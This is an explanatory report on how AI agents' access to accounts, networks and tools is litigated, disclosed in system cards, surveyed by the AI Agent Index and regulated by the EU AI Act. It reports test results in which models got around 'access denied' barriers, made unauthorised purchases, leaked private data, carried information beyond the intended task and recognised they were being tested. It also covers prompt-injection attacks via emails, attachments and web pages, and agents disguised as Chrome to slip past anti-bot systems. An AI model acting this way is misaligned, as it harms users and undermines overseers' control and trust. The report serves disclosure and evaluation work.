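Amazon had a useful precedent from 2016, when the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled for Facebook against a company called Power Ventures. The court held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even when users had voluntarily shared their passwords (Jones Day, 2026). Early in 2026, a district court applied similar reasoning to Comet. It found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, according to The Fashion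 Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*. It ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

Perplexity appealed, arguing that its agent, shopping at a customer's direction, acts no differently from a person who visits the same site with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On this view, the agent should have the user's access because it is doing the user's work. The argument has some force, since people already use password managers and screen readers on shopping sites without asking each shop for permission. If a shop could make it a computer crime to use any such tool, it would have a great deal of power over how customers read its pages and compare its prices.

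On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order. The judges held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. They wrote that Comet's assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

The comparison between Comet's assistant and an ordinary browser is imperfect. The assistant takes screenshots of Amazon's pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site, according to the opinion as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). An ordinary browser doesn't send a customer's account pages to another company to decide where to click. Amazon has a reasonable interest in knowing when an assistant does this, even if the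 customer has agreed to it.

The judges limited the ruling to "access" under the hacking laws and to the facts before them, and left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. They did not rule that an agent may hide what it is. An agent could have all of its user's access and still identify itself, so Perplexity's best argument doesn't justify concealment. But shops can use the identification to block agents, so a maker that identifies its agents may lose customers to one that doesn't.

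Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon now relies more on contract law, which the judges had left open as an option. The appeal decided only whether Perplexity had to stay off the site while the case continued, and the case went back to the district court.

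The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, after asking Meta to remove the store from the agent and being refused. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a notice that an unauthorised AI agent violated the store's conditions of use. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would access the store, that Muse didn't identify itself and that it appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. The last claim may be compatible with Meta's description of its secure storage, since a system can store a password without showing it to the model.

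Amazon detected Muse even though, according to Amazon, the agent didn't identify itself. Muse's browser runs on a dedicated virtual machine, which probably makes its traffic easier to recognise than Comet's. This design may also weaken Meta's legal position, because the Ninth Circuit's reasoning depended on Comet users reaching Amazon through their own computers, whereas Muse users reach it through a machine that Meta provides. A court might therefore decide that Meta, and not only the user, had accessed the site. The same question could arise for ChatGPT's cloud browser.

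Users also face some legal risk. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, asked whether Amazon could sue Comet's users if Perplexity is not responsible for the access. Such a lawsuit seems unlikely, but a shop can close a customer's account, and a customer who has broken a bank's password rules may find it harder to dispute a payment. Amazon and Citi have both said publicly that they don't allow such access, so an agent's maker could warn users of these risks before they connect an account.

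## What the system cards of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

People who connect an agent to a bank or a shop learn what it can do mostly from help pages and settings screens. AI companies also publish a much longer document, the system card, when they release a new model (Google calls its version a model card). Most cards describe the model, while other pages cover the product built around it, so the card is usually not the place to look up what a product can access.

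### From model cards to system cards

In a 2019 paper, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a model card with each model, a page or two giving its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a model that detects smiles in photographs, with error rates broken down by age and gender. A model like that does only one thing, so describing it came close to describing the product.

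Meta used the name "system card" in 2022 for an explanation of how several models together rank posts on Instagram. OpenAI adopted the name for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. By then, developers were giving their models access to browsers and code environments, and a few cards began to cover the product as well as the model. Such cards are still rare, and most of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index survey have none.

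Google still calls its documents model cards, and they still describe models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of all the cards the company has published, lists Gemini 4 Argon (updated on 13 October 2026) and dozens of other models, but has no entry for the Gemini app. The entry that sounds most like an agent, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, is also a model. It produces clicks and keystrokes that a developer's own software carries out, so the developer decides which browser and accounts it can reach.

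According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), these cards are meant to give "essential information on Gemini models", including known limitations and safety performance. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company promised more information than in earlier cards about training data, distribution and intended uses, hoping to help developers. The cards are therefore intended for people who build products and choose their permissions, not for people deciding whether to connect an email account to one.

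Anthropic's cards are also about models, but the company distinguishes between versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two configurations of a single model, with the same weights. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. These safeguards affect what Claude will agree to do, but a customer also needs to know which files and networks Claude can reach.

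A system card for a model can't easily state whether the model has internet access, because the same model is used in several products with different settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both are available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models. Codex's cloud agent is offline by default, while code run in ChatGPT Work apparently isn't. In a product built on the API, the outside developer decides whether the model has internet access.

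### The ChatGPT agent card of July 2025

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how a card can cover a product. ChatGPT agent, now retired, combined a remote browser, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. A chapter of the card on "product-specific" risks matches each risk with the limits OpenAI placed on the product.

The agent's terminal could make only GET requests, the kind a browser uses to fetch a page, and only for images or certain datasets, such as official government statistics. A GET request can carry private data in the web address, so limiting what the terminal could fetch was probably more useful than limiting the type of request. OpenAI turned memory off at launch because a prompt injection might be used to extract what ChatGPT remembered about the user. The agent was supposed to ask the user before completing any action that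 affected the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email. When its browser was signed in to a sensitive account, "Watch Mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation.

OpenAI also reported how often the model followed some of these rules. It asked for confirmation before 91.0% of the relevant actions, which OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. For purchases and for changes to who can see a document, the rate was 100%. The agent refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as bank transfers, 89% of the time, compared with 98% for its predecessor, the browser agent Operator, when running on the o3 model.

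The prompt-injection results help explain the product's tight limits. One test used attacks designed to make the agent fetch private data and send it out through the browser. The model resisted 67% of these attacks, compared with 75% for Operator on o3. These figures exclude the effect of the product's monitors and filters. Still, since the model alone failed about a third of the time, it was sensible to limit the private data the agent could access and the ways it could send that data out.

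OpenAI said that the terminal limits, the memory restriction and Watch Mode applied at launch and that it might revisit them. It is hard to tell from the card whether it did, because the card is dated July 2025 and opens with no notice about later changes. OpenAI did add a line to the top of its launch announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), calling the post outdated. Some months after the launch, the AI Agent Index's entry on ChatGPT agent listed chat history and stored memories among the things the agent could access. OpenAI may have turned memory on by then, or the compilers may have been describing ChatGPT in general.

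ChatGPT Work was released a year later with much less restrictive settings. It has memory and an apparently open network connection, and it can run scheduled tasks when nobody is watching. Watch Mode was meant to prevent such unsupervised activity in sensitive accounts.

OpenAI may have loosened these limits because its models had become harder to trick. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol when it had 15 attempts at each scenario. But Astra's published results can't have been the public justification for Work's open network default, because Willison described that default four days before Astra came out on 3 September. A card for Work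 modelled on the 2025 one would have given the old limit, the new one and the reason for the change.

### What OpenAI published about Dots

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on Dots to the Astra system card, an approach closer to the 2025 disclosures. Dots handle recurring work, follow up in ChatGPT and by text message, email and Slack, and often delegate to sub-agents.

The table shows how OpenAI covered each affordance in the introduction and product chapter of the ChatGPT agent card, in the Dots appendix, and in its help pages and announcements about ChatGPT. "Partly stated" means a reader can tell the affordance exists but can't learn its limits or its default setting.

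| Affordance | ChatGPT agent card (2025) | Dots appendix (2026) | Other OpenAI pages (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | Stated: the terminal could fetch only images and certain datasets | Not stated in the sections on robustness, alignment or safeguards | Partly stated: covered for ordinary Chat and Codex, but not the default in Work |
| Code execution | Stated: a terminal with limited network access | Partly stated: a second model reviews some commands that run outside a sandbox | Partly stated: the data analysis page covers only Python |
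| Files | Partly stated: the agent makes slides and spreadsheets and can read Google Drive | Partly stated: tests involved attachments and shared documents | Partly stated: outsiders found Work's shared folders by testing |
| Memory | Stated: off at launch | Partly stated: in one test, successive tasks shared a persistent environment | Stated, though the summary that users see may be incomplete |
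| Connected accounts | Stated: connectors, with Google Drive as an example | Partly stated: email and Slack, without permission scopes | Stated: four levels of approval |
| Browser control | Stated: a remote browser, with Watch Mode in sensitive accounts | Partly stated: tests involved browsing and shopping | Stated: separate logins and approval for new sites |
| Sub-agents | Not stated | Partly stated: Dots often delegate to them | Known in Work from Willison's tests |
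| Scheduled tasks | Not stated | Partly stated: Dots handle recurring work | Stated: times, triggers and a limit on runs |
| Spending | Stated: approval before purchases | Partly stated: OpenAI tested whether the reviewing model stops unapproved payments | Stated: approval for every Wallet purchase |

OpenAI clearly stated six of the nine items in the 2025 card. The Dots appendix has no "stated" entries, and most of its "partly stated" ones come from descriptions of tests. For example, a reader can infer that Dots open attachments because OpenAI reports that testers tried to attack them through attachments. Such descriptions are a poor guide to the product because testers may give an agent more or less access than customers do.

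The appendix has much better information on how Dots behave. In one test, OpenAI sent a Dot 500 simulated emails, of which 166 were attacks written by an automated attacker that knew the Dot's tools and rules. It repeated this 100 times and recorded no successful attack. Human testers were more successful at first. OpenAI then changed the rules on when a Dot must ask for approval and retested some of the scenarios. It says it is still working on known vulnerabilities, but that attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, along with very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

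OpenAI also ran a test that is relevant to anyone who leaves a Dot running for a long time. It gave Dots a sequence of related tasks in one environment, and the limits on what they could do often changed between tasks without the user mentioning it. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of samples for going beyond the intended task when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7% when there were ten. None of the violations was severe, and a typical one was carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. An accountant with two clients might still consider that serious, and to guard against it would need to know what a Dot keeps when a task ends and how to clear it, which can't be learned from a test result.

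### Whether customers get the system that OpenAI tested

A test result applies to a customer only if the customer's product has much the same tools, instructions and safeguards as the tested system. OpenAI's workplace tests show how much difference one of these can make. The model worked in realistic messaging, email, browsing and sales applications, with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. OpenAI counted how often the model caused harm, such as spending money without authority or leaking private data.

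OpenAI ran the tests with and without a "confirmation policy", a set of instructions on when the model must stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for customers.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
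| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration, without the policy | 14.1% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration, with the policy | 8.8% | 4.5% |

Suppose a company uses Sol for purchasing and is considering Astra. Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions is 31.2 percentage points lower than Sol's without the written policy, but only 3.1 points lower with it. The company presumably already has the policy, so it already gets about nine-tenths of the apparent benefit of switching.

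Leaks of private data follow a different pattern. The policy reduced them considerably for Sol but made no real difference for Astra. For GPT-5.6 Terra, another of the earlier models, the leak rate fell from 9.6% to 4.6% with the policy. Without the policy, Terra's rate was more than twice Astra's in these tests, but in the default customer configuration, which includes the policy, the two rates were practically the same.

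Researchers studying the model's own tendencies need the results without the policy, as do outside developers whose products won't include it, while ordinary subscribers need the results with it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both and marking which is the default. But the default figures probably depend on users reading the approval requests. The test seems likely to treat a pause for approval as a safe outcome, in which case it can't count the users who would have clicked "Allow" on a bad purchase.

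OpenAI left the product's safeguards out of many of the other tests in the Astra card, and it generally acknowledges this. One test measured how often a model looks for a way around a barrier, such as an "access denied" message. Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, but OpenAI notes that the missing safeguards would plausibly have stopped many of these attempts. In its deception tests, OpenAI left out standard instructions that all its products include to prevent deception. ChatGPT users should therefore see less deception than OpenAI measured, but users of another company's product that runs on the same model may not.

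A mismatch between the tested and default configurations can also make a model look more capable than the one on sale. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but said its results reflected "Daybreak Blue access, not the default production configuration". Daybreak Blue is a form of access for defensive security work, so ordinary subscribers shouldn't expect the same performance.

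Web access makes one of the largest differences to a model's test results. OpenAI's original card for o3 gave a hallucination rate of 33% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI retested o3 with browsing and reported a rate of 2.4%. Google accounted for this difference by publishing two scores for Gemini 3 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions: 37.5% without tools and 45.8% with search and code execution.

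There is sometimes a good reason to test a model without a tool that customers have. ChatGPT agent could always browse, but where browsing mattered, OpenAI included only versions without it in the system card's charts of dangerous capabilities. With browsing, a model might have looked up an answer that it was supposed to work out, and its score would have exaggerated its ability to reason. But these scores address only part of the concern about misuse, because a person who wants dangerous information doesn't care whether the model reasoned it out or found it online.

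Anthropic has reported similar gaps between its models and its products. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes some declines in safety that the company largely addressed through claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also reports that Claude handled harmful requests better with claude.ai's system prompt than through the API without one. A business that builds a chatbot on the API with its own short prompt may therefore get a less careful Claude than the one its staff tried on claude.ai.

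Even a test that matches the tools and instructions of a deployed system may not show how the model behaves in use if the model can tell it is being tested. OpenAI's latest card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, argued that people should assume future versions will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. That seems too strong a prediction to make from two models, but the concern is a good reason to give more weight to evidence from real use, such as OpenAI's simulation with its employees' coding tasks. In that simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

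### Published system prompts

A product's system prompt is likely to describe what the product can do, because developers write it for the model that will use those abilities. Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, with dated versions for different models, so outsiders can see when the company changes how Claude should behave. OpenAI and Google offered less for their main chat products in 2025.

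The prompts Anthropic published did not include the tool descriptions. In May 2025, Willison compared the official prompt for Claude 4 with a leaked copy and found that it omitted the long instructions for tools such as web search. He praised Anthropic for publishing the prompt but called the omission a big disappointment. Anthropic may have changed its practice since, but at that time readers could learn how Claude should talk about a sensitive subject but not which operations it could carry out.

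Tool descriptions would be much more useful than the rest of the prompt for filling in the table above, because they name each operation. They already exist as text, so publishing them would take little work. But a description of a tool for running code might not mention that the sandbox has an open network connection.

Publishing these descriptions probably helps attackers a little, but the descriptions tend to leak anyway, and attackers are more likely than ordinary users to look for a leaked copy. OpenAI accepted this risk for one product when it released the command-line version of Codex as open-source software in 2025, which let anyone read its instructions and tool definitions. ChatGPT Work runs on Codex's harness, so outsiders can learn something about Work from the public code, though it wouldn't show everything OpenAI has added.

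### The case for keeping access out of system cards

Developers can reasonably argue that a system card is a safety report and that details of access belong in product documentation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, the site that hosts its cards, describes their subject as technical safety work, including test results, risks and improvements. The cards are also already long. OpenAI's Astra card, as first published, has 70 pages before its chapter on dangerous capabilities, and few customers would look there to learn whether network access is on by default. A help page is easier to find and can explain how to change the setting.

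Products also change more often than models do. OpenAI added sign-in to ChatGPT's cloud browser between model releases, for example, so a list of affordances in a system card could be out of date within weeks. Many settings also depend on the customer's plan or administrator.

This objection is weaker now that the companies revise their cards. OpenAI recorded six dated changes to the Astra card in the first 26 days, including the new appendix on Dots and corrections to health scores from a test it found it had misconfigured. Anthropic published corrections to its Fable 5 card two days after release. A company that can correct a mislabelled chart within days could also record that a browser can now sign in to accounts.

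Access is also not clearly separate from safety. OpenAI turned off ChatGPT agent's memory and restricted its terminal as defences against prompt injection, so it had to describe these limits to explain why the product was safe. Similarly, OpenAI's summary of the system card for GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, lists "agent sandboxing and configurable network access" among the product-level protections. If a limit on access counts as a safeguard, then removing it is also relevant to safety.

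The developers' argument is stronger where their other pages supply what the cards leave out, and OpenAI's do so for five of the nine affordances: memory, connected accounts, browser control, scheduled tasks and spending. The help pages are often more useful than a card, since they explain how to approve an action or disconnect an account. For instance, the product chapter of the ChatGPT agent card omitted scheduled tasks, but OpenAI's help page for the agent told users where to review, pause and delete them.

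The remaining gaps are in network access, code, files and sub-agents. Users see these parts of a product least, since none of them needs a button or a sign-in screen, and a leak is most likely to go unnoticed there. A person who has read both the Dots appendix and the help pages can't tell whether a Dot's code can contact any website, or whether a sub-agent has all the access of the Dot that started it.

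Anthropic's documentation fills more of this gap by covering the default network settings in Claude's chat product and the sandbox in Claude Code. The split between system cards and documentation that developers defend can therefore work, and Anthropic doesn't need to repeat all these details in a card. It worked less well for Claude Desktop's browser files, for which Hanff found no documentation.

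Even on good help pages, the old text usually disappears when the company makes an update, and readers may not be able to tell what changed or when. Release notes could record these changes, but OpenAI's left out the changes to ChatGPT's code environment. System cards mostly avoid this problem. The Astra card has a change log that shows how OpenAI has revised its results, and a researcher can consult it when judging whether a test from early September still applies to today's product. There is no equivalent log for the network settings, folders and tools of the products that run on Astra.

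## The AI Agent Index: a survey of what 30 agents' developers publish

The AI Agent Index is a public database of what developers have disclosed about 30 AI agents. It is the broadest evidence available on whether developers publicly state what their agents can access. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers built the database and what they found. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make 10 of the agents. The other 20 come from companies such as Microsoft, Salesforce and Perplexity, and by the researchers' count, none of these 20 agents has its own system card.

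### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The researchers searched for prominent agents with AI research tools and found 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, make changes outside the chat, and handle vague instructions. It also had to be important by at least one measure, such as 10,000 online searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. It had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. This excluded agents that only write code, but Claude Code qualified because people can use it for other tasks.

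Of the 30 agents that passed, 12 are chat products, 5 work mainly through a browser or the user's device, and 13 are enterprise platforms. Businesses use these platforms to build agents that, for example, update a customer's record when an email arrives.

The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all, describing the agents as of 31 December 2025. Several fields concern access: what the agent can observe, what it can act on, what it remembers, which actions need approval, and whether it runs in a sandbox. No field is devoted to spending, scheduled tasks or sub-agents.

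Seven of the researchers each covered certain fields for all the agents, which should make the entries easier to compare. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team discussed the 37 on which reviewers disagreed. They also had GPT-5.2 use web searches to look for errors in the entries, and checked its suggestions by hand. They wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something didn't exist.

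On 12 December 2025, the team sent developers the draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January, a period that included Christmas and New Year. Only 23% replied, and the team received substantive comments on four of the 30 agents.

### What developers publish about access

The AI Agent Index found no public information for 227 of its 1,350 fields, or 17%. This figure makes developers look more open than they are, because some fields are almost impossible to leave blank. The 45 fields for each agent seem to include its name, its website and four items used to decide whether it qualified for the index, such as search traffic.

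A filled field may also contain little, since the average entry is 14 words long. The entry for what Claude Code can act on is "File system, bash commands, MCP". This is accurate, but a user would still need to know which files Claude Code can open and when it has to ask for permission.

The table gives the number of agents for which the researchers found each kind of information.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
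|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A clear statement on conduct on the web | 14 |
| Sandboxing or a virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Stable identifiers for websites to check | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

MCP support is among the easiest things to find, especially for enterprise platforms, 12 of which have it. But MCP support doesn't show which tools are initially connected or whether those tools can write as well as read.

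Sandboxing is a better guide to what an agent can't reach, but developers document it for fewer than a third of the agents. A documented sandbox may also be off by default, as Claude Code's is, so not all of the documented sandboxes protect people from the start.

The AI Agent Index found no clear statement for 16 agents about their conduct on the web, which includes matters such as CAPTCHAs and robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Developers of six agents explicitly say that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, respect robots.txt. These statements may not cover an agent working for a particular user. Perplexity argues that its assistant doesn't have to obey the file when it fetches a page for someone, because it is acting like a human assistant.

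Developers give little help to banks and shops that want to recognise agents. Seven of the 30 agents have both a stable label and published internet addresses that a site can check. Only ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Claude Code's entry lists labels but no fixed addresses.

Another six agents look like ordinary Chrome users, with a Chrome-like label and a home or local internet address. The University of Cambridge, where lead author Leon Staufer studies, said in *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that these features were designed to mimic people and get past anti-bot protections. Some developers do intend this, such as Browser Use, which markets its agent as able to bypass anti-bot systems and browse "like a human". But an agent built into a Chromium browser on the user's computer will normally look like Chrome unless its developer changes the label, so the six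 developers may not all have meant to disguise their agents. The agents are equally hard for a shop to recognise whether or not the resemblance is deliberate.

### The gaps in safety information

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the types of risk evaluated, the developer's own safety results, outside testing, benchmark results, bug bounties and known incidents. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) are empty, compared with 8% of the entries in the rest of the database.

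Part of this difference comes from how the AI Agent Index defined the fields. It found known incidents or security concerns for only five agents, and an empty incident field may mean that nothing has gone wrong. Without that field, at least 52% of the safety fields would still be empty.

The first published breakdown by type of agent contained an error that changed the ranking:

| Type of agent | Safety fields | Empty, as published in February 2026 | Empty, after revision |
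|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 104 | 63% | 66% (69 fields) |
| Browser | 40 | 64% | 60% (24 fields) |
| Chat | 96 | 43% | 44% (42 fields) |

The University of Cambridge reported that browser agents had the most missing safety information, with 64% of fields empty. That figure seems to come from 67 empty fields out of 104, but 104 is the total for the 13 enterprise agents, at eight fields each. The five browser agents have only 40 fields. The Index team apparently swapped the two labels. It published a revised paper in May, but the university's article still has the old ranking. The difference between the two types is too small to matter much, because a single browser agent accounts for a fifth of the browser fields.

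The lower figure for chat agents is more meaningful. Ten of the 12 come from the three leading American laboratories or from Chinese companies. These developers mostly run their own models, and the laboratories publish safety tests of theirs. Most enterprise developers buy their models from someone else and treat safety mainly as data security and compliance. They also leave many decisions about access to the customer. For seven of the 13 enterprise agents, the documentation describes guardrails that customers can add but no sandboxing.

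HubSpot's Breeze agents are a typical case. The customer decides whether an agent's actions need approval. Approval is the default, but an agent triggered by a change in the data can work in the background without it. HubSpot publishes compliance certificates and says that a company called PacketLabs tested the product's security by trying to break into it, but it doesn't publish the method or the results.

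Developers publish the least information about the agents that people supervise least. The researchers rated autonomy on a scale from level one, where the user directs every step, to level five, where the user only watches. Browser agents were at levels four and five, and enterprise agents often reached levels three to five once a business had deployed them. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* on the 2025 edition, 13 agents had "frontier levels of autonomy", and developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

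Staufer concluded that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety. That is clearly true of product descriptions but less so of test results, since capability benchmarks are public for only nine agents and the developer's own safety results for five. The reason is probably commercial, since a list of supported tools helps to sell a product, while a failed safety test may put customers off or help someone sue. Most developers have little reason to publish limits and test results unless a customer or regulator asks for them.

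### Four system cards or two

Staufer and colleagues give two counts of system cards written for an agent rather than a model. Their main findings list four: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Their case study of ChatGPT agent lists only two, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

The AI Agent Index may have applied a stricter standard in the case study. Claude Code's entry, which is printed in full, cites the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 because the card has a section on the misuse of agents. The card is useful evidence about Claude Code, but it is about the model, not the product.

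Even the count of two is generous, because Gemini 2.5 Computer Use is a model and isn't in the Index's list of 30 agents. On a strict reading, ChatGPT agent is the only clear case, and Codex is a possible second. The main finding holds on any of these counts, because at least 26 of the 30 agents had no card of their own.

### What a survey of public statements can miss

The AI Agent Index is based on what developers published and sometimes on a product's interface, but not on tests of how the agents behaved. It therefore shows whether a developer publicly stated what an agent can access, but usually not whether the statement was true.

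A field that was filled in could therefore be wrong. A careful annotator working from OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's code environment would have recorded the environment as isolated, although the flaw that Check Point Research found may well have been open on the cutoff date.

An undocumented permission is even harder to catch this way. Claude Desktop had written the first of its browser files on Hanff's Mac before the cutoff, but no one reported them until April. The paper's case study of Comet covers two prompt-injection attacks but omits the hidden extensions, which SquareX had already described.

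The AI Agent Index does sometimes include outside evidence that contradicts a developer. It notes that Perplexity publishes labels for its web traffic, but that the internet company Cloudflare had documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers posing as Chrome. Claude Code's entry includes both Anthropic's promise to respect robots.txt and reports from website operators that Anthropic's crawlers had seemed to ignore their wishes. Such evidence makes the entries more reliable, but it is available only when someone else has investigated.

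An empty field can make a company look less careful than it is, because the company may have good safeguards that it hasn't published. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a documented safety framework, but the AI Agent Index cautions that the other developers may have frameworks they haven't made public. The search also covered only English and Chinese documents.

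*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a similar project, gives some idea of how much a careful search can miss. It scored 13 AI companies on 100 disclosures each. For six of them, the researchers compared their own search with an AI agent's. The agent found useful information that people had overlooked on an average of 13 disclosures per company, though it also returned irrelevant material. Staufer's team used an AI search too, which should have filled some similar gaps.

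Replies from companies also raised scores in that project by almost 10 points out of 100 on average. Staufer's team had much less help, receiving substantive comments on only four agents. Replies from more developers would probably have filled some of the index's 227 empty fields.

### Whether the Foundation Model Transparency Index covers access

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better known than the AI Agent Index, but it covers companies' main models rather than their products. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect a harder test, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new and others had become stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

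Only one of the 100 indicators deals directly with tools. It covers whether a company discloses which agent protocols, such as MCP, its model supports. Nine companies did, while OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Midjourney did not. Naming the protocol earns the point, even if the company lists no tools or permissions. No indicator covers whether a product has internet access, runs code, remembers conversations or can act in a user's accounts.

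Two other indicators come close. Companies earn the first by publishing the default system prompt from at least one place where the model is available. Anthropic earned this point for Claude 4, although the published prompt left out the tool descriptions. Companies earn the second by publishing a log of changes to the model. All 13 received that point, including OpenAI, whose release notes a few months later omitted the new abilities of ChatGPT's code environment.

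IBM's results show that a good score for a model may reveal little about an agent. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, and disclosed everything Wan and colleagues asked about training data and computing power. But Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent running on its own for four products in the AI Agent Index, including IBM's agent platform, watsonx Orchestrate.

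### The 2024 edition and changes since February 2026

The first AI Agent Index covered 67 systems as of 31 December 2024. It also found little public information about safety policies and testing, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* on that edition. It is hard to tell whether disclosure has improved since then, because the 2025 edition covers fewer agents, chosen by different criteria, and keeps only nine of the earlier fields unchanged.

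The 2025 edition had 198 empty fields in February and 227 after a revision in May, so the February figure makes developers look slightly more open than the current data does. The team accepts further corrections through a form, but the entries still describe agents as they were at the end of 2025.

Several of the products have changed a lot since then. ChatGPT agent, the best-documented agent in the survey, is no longer available. ChatGPT Work, Dots and Muse came out after the cutoff, so the Index has no entries for them.

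## The EU AI Act: who receives the technical documentation

The developers in the AI Agent Index mostly decided for themselves what to publish. The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Companies must document their models in detail and, for some uses, the products that contain them, including how those products interact with outside software. But most of this documentation goes to regulators or other companies, and the part that reaches the public contains little about what a product can access.

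The Act places most duties on providers, the companies that develop an AI model or system and put it on the market. It places fewer on deployers, who use a system in their work. Someone who uses an agent only in their private life is neither. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and power products such as ChatGPT.

### The duties and their dates

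In July 2026, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, days before they were due to apply on 2 August. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both late. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, with extra time for models already on the market before 2 August 2025.

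| Duty | Who receives the information | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a person is dealing with an AI (Article 50) | That person | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content (Article 50) | Anyone with a suitable detector | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Instructions for a high-risk system (Article 13) | Deployers | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
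| Technical file on a high-risk system (Annex IV) | Authorities and outside assessors | The same dates |
| Entry in the EU database of high-risk systems | The public, with exceptions | In effect, 2 December 2027 |
| Documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XI) | The AI Office, and national authorities through it, on request | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market |
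| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Those companies | The same dates |
| Summary of the content used for training (Article 53) | The public | The same dates |

### Telling people that they are dealing with an AI

Article 50 requires providers to design chatbots and other interactive systems so that people know by their first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

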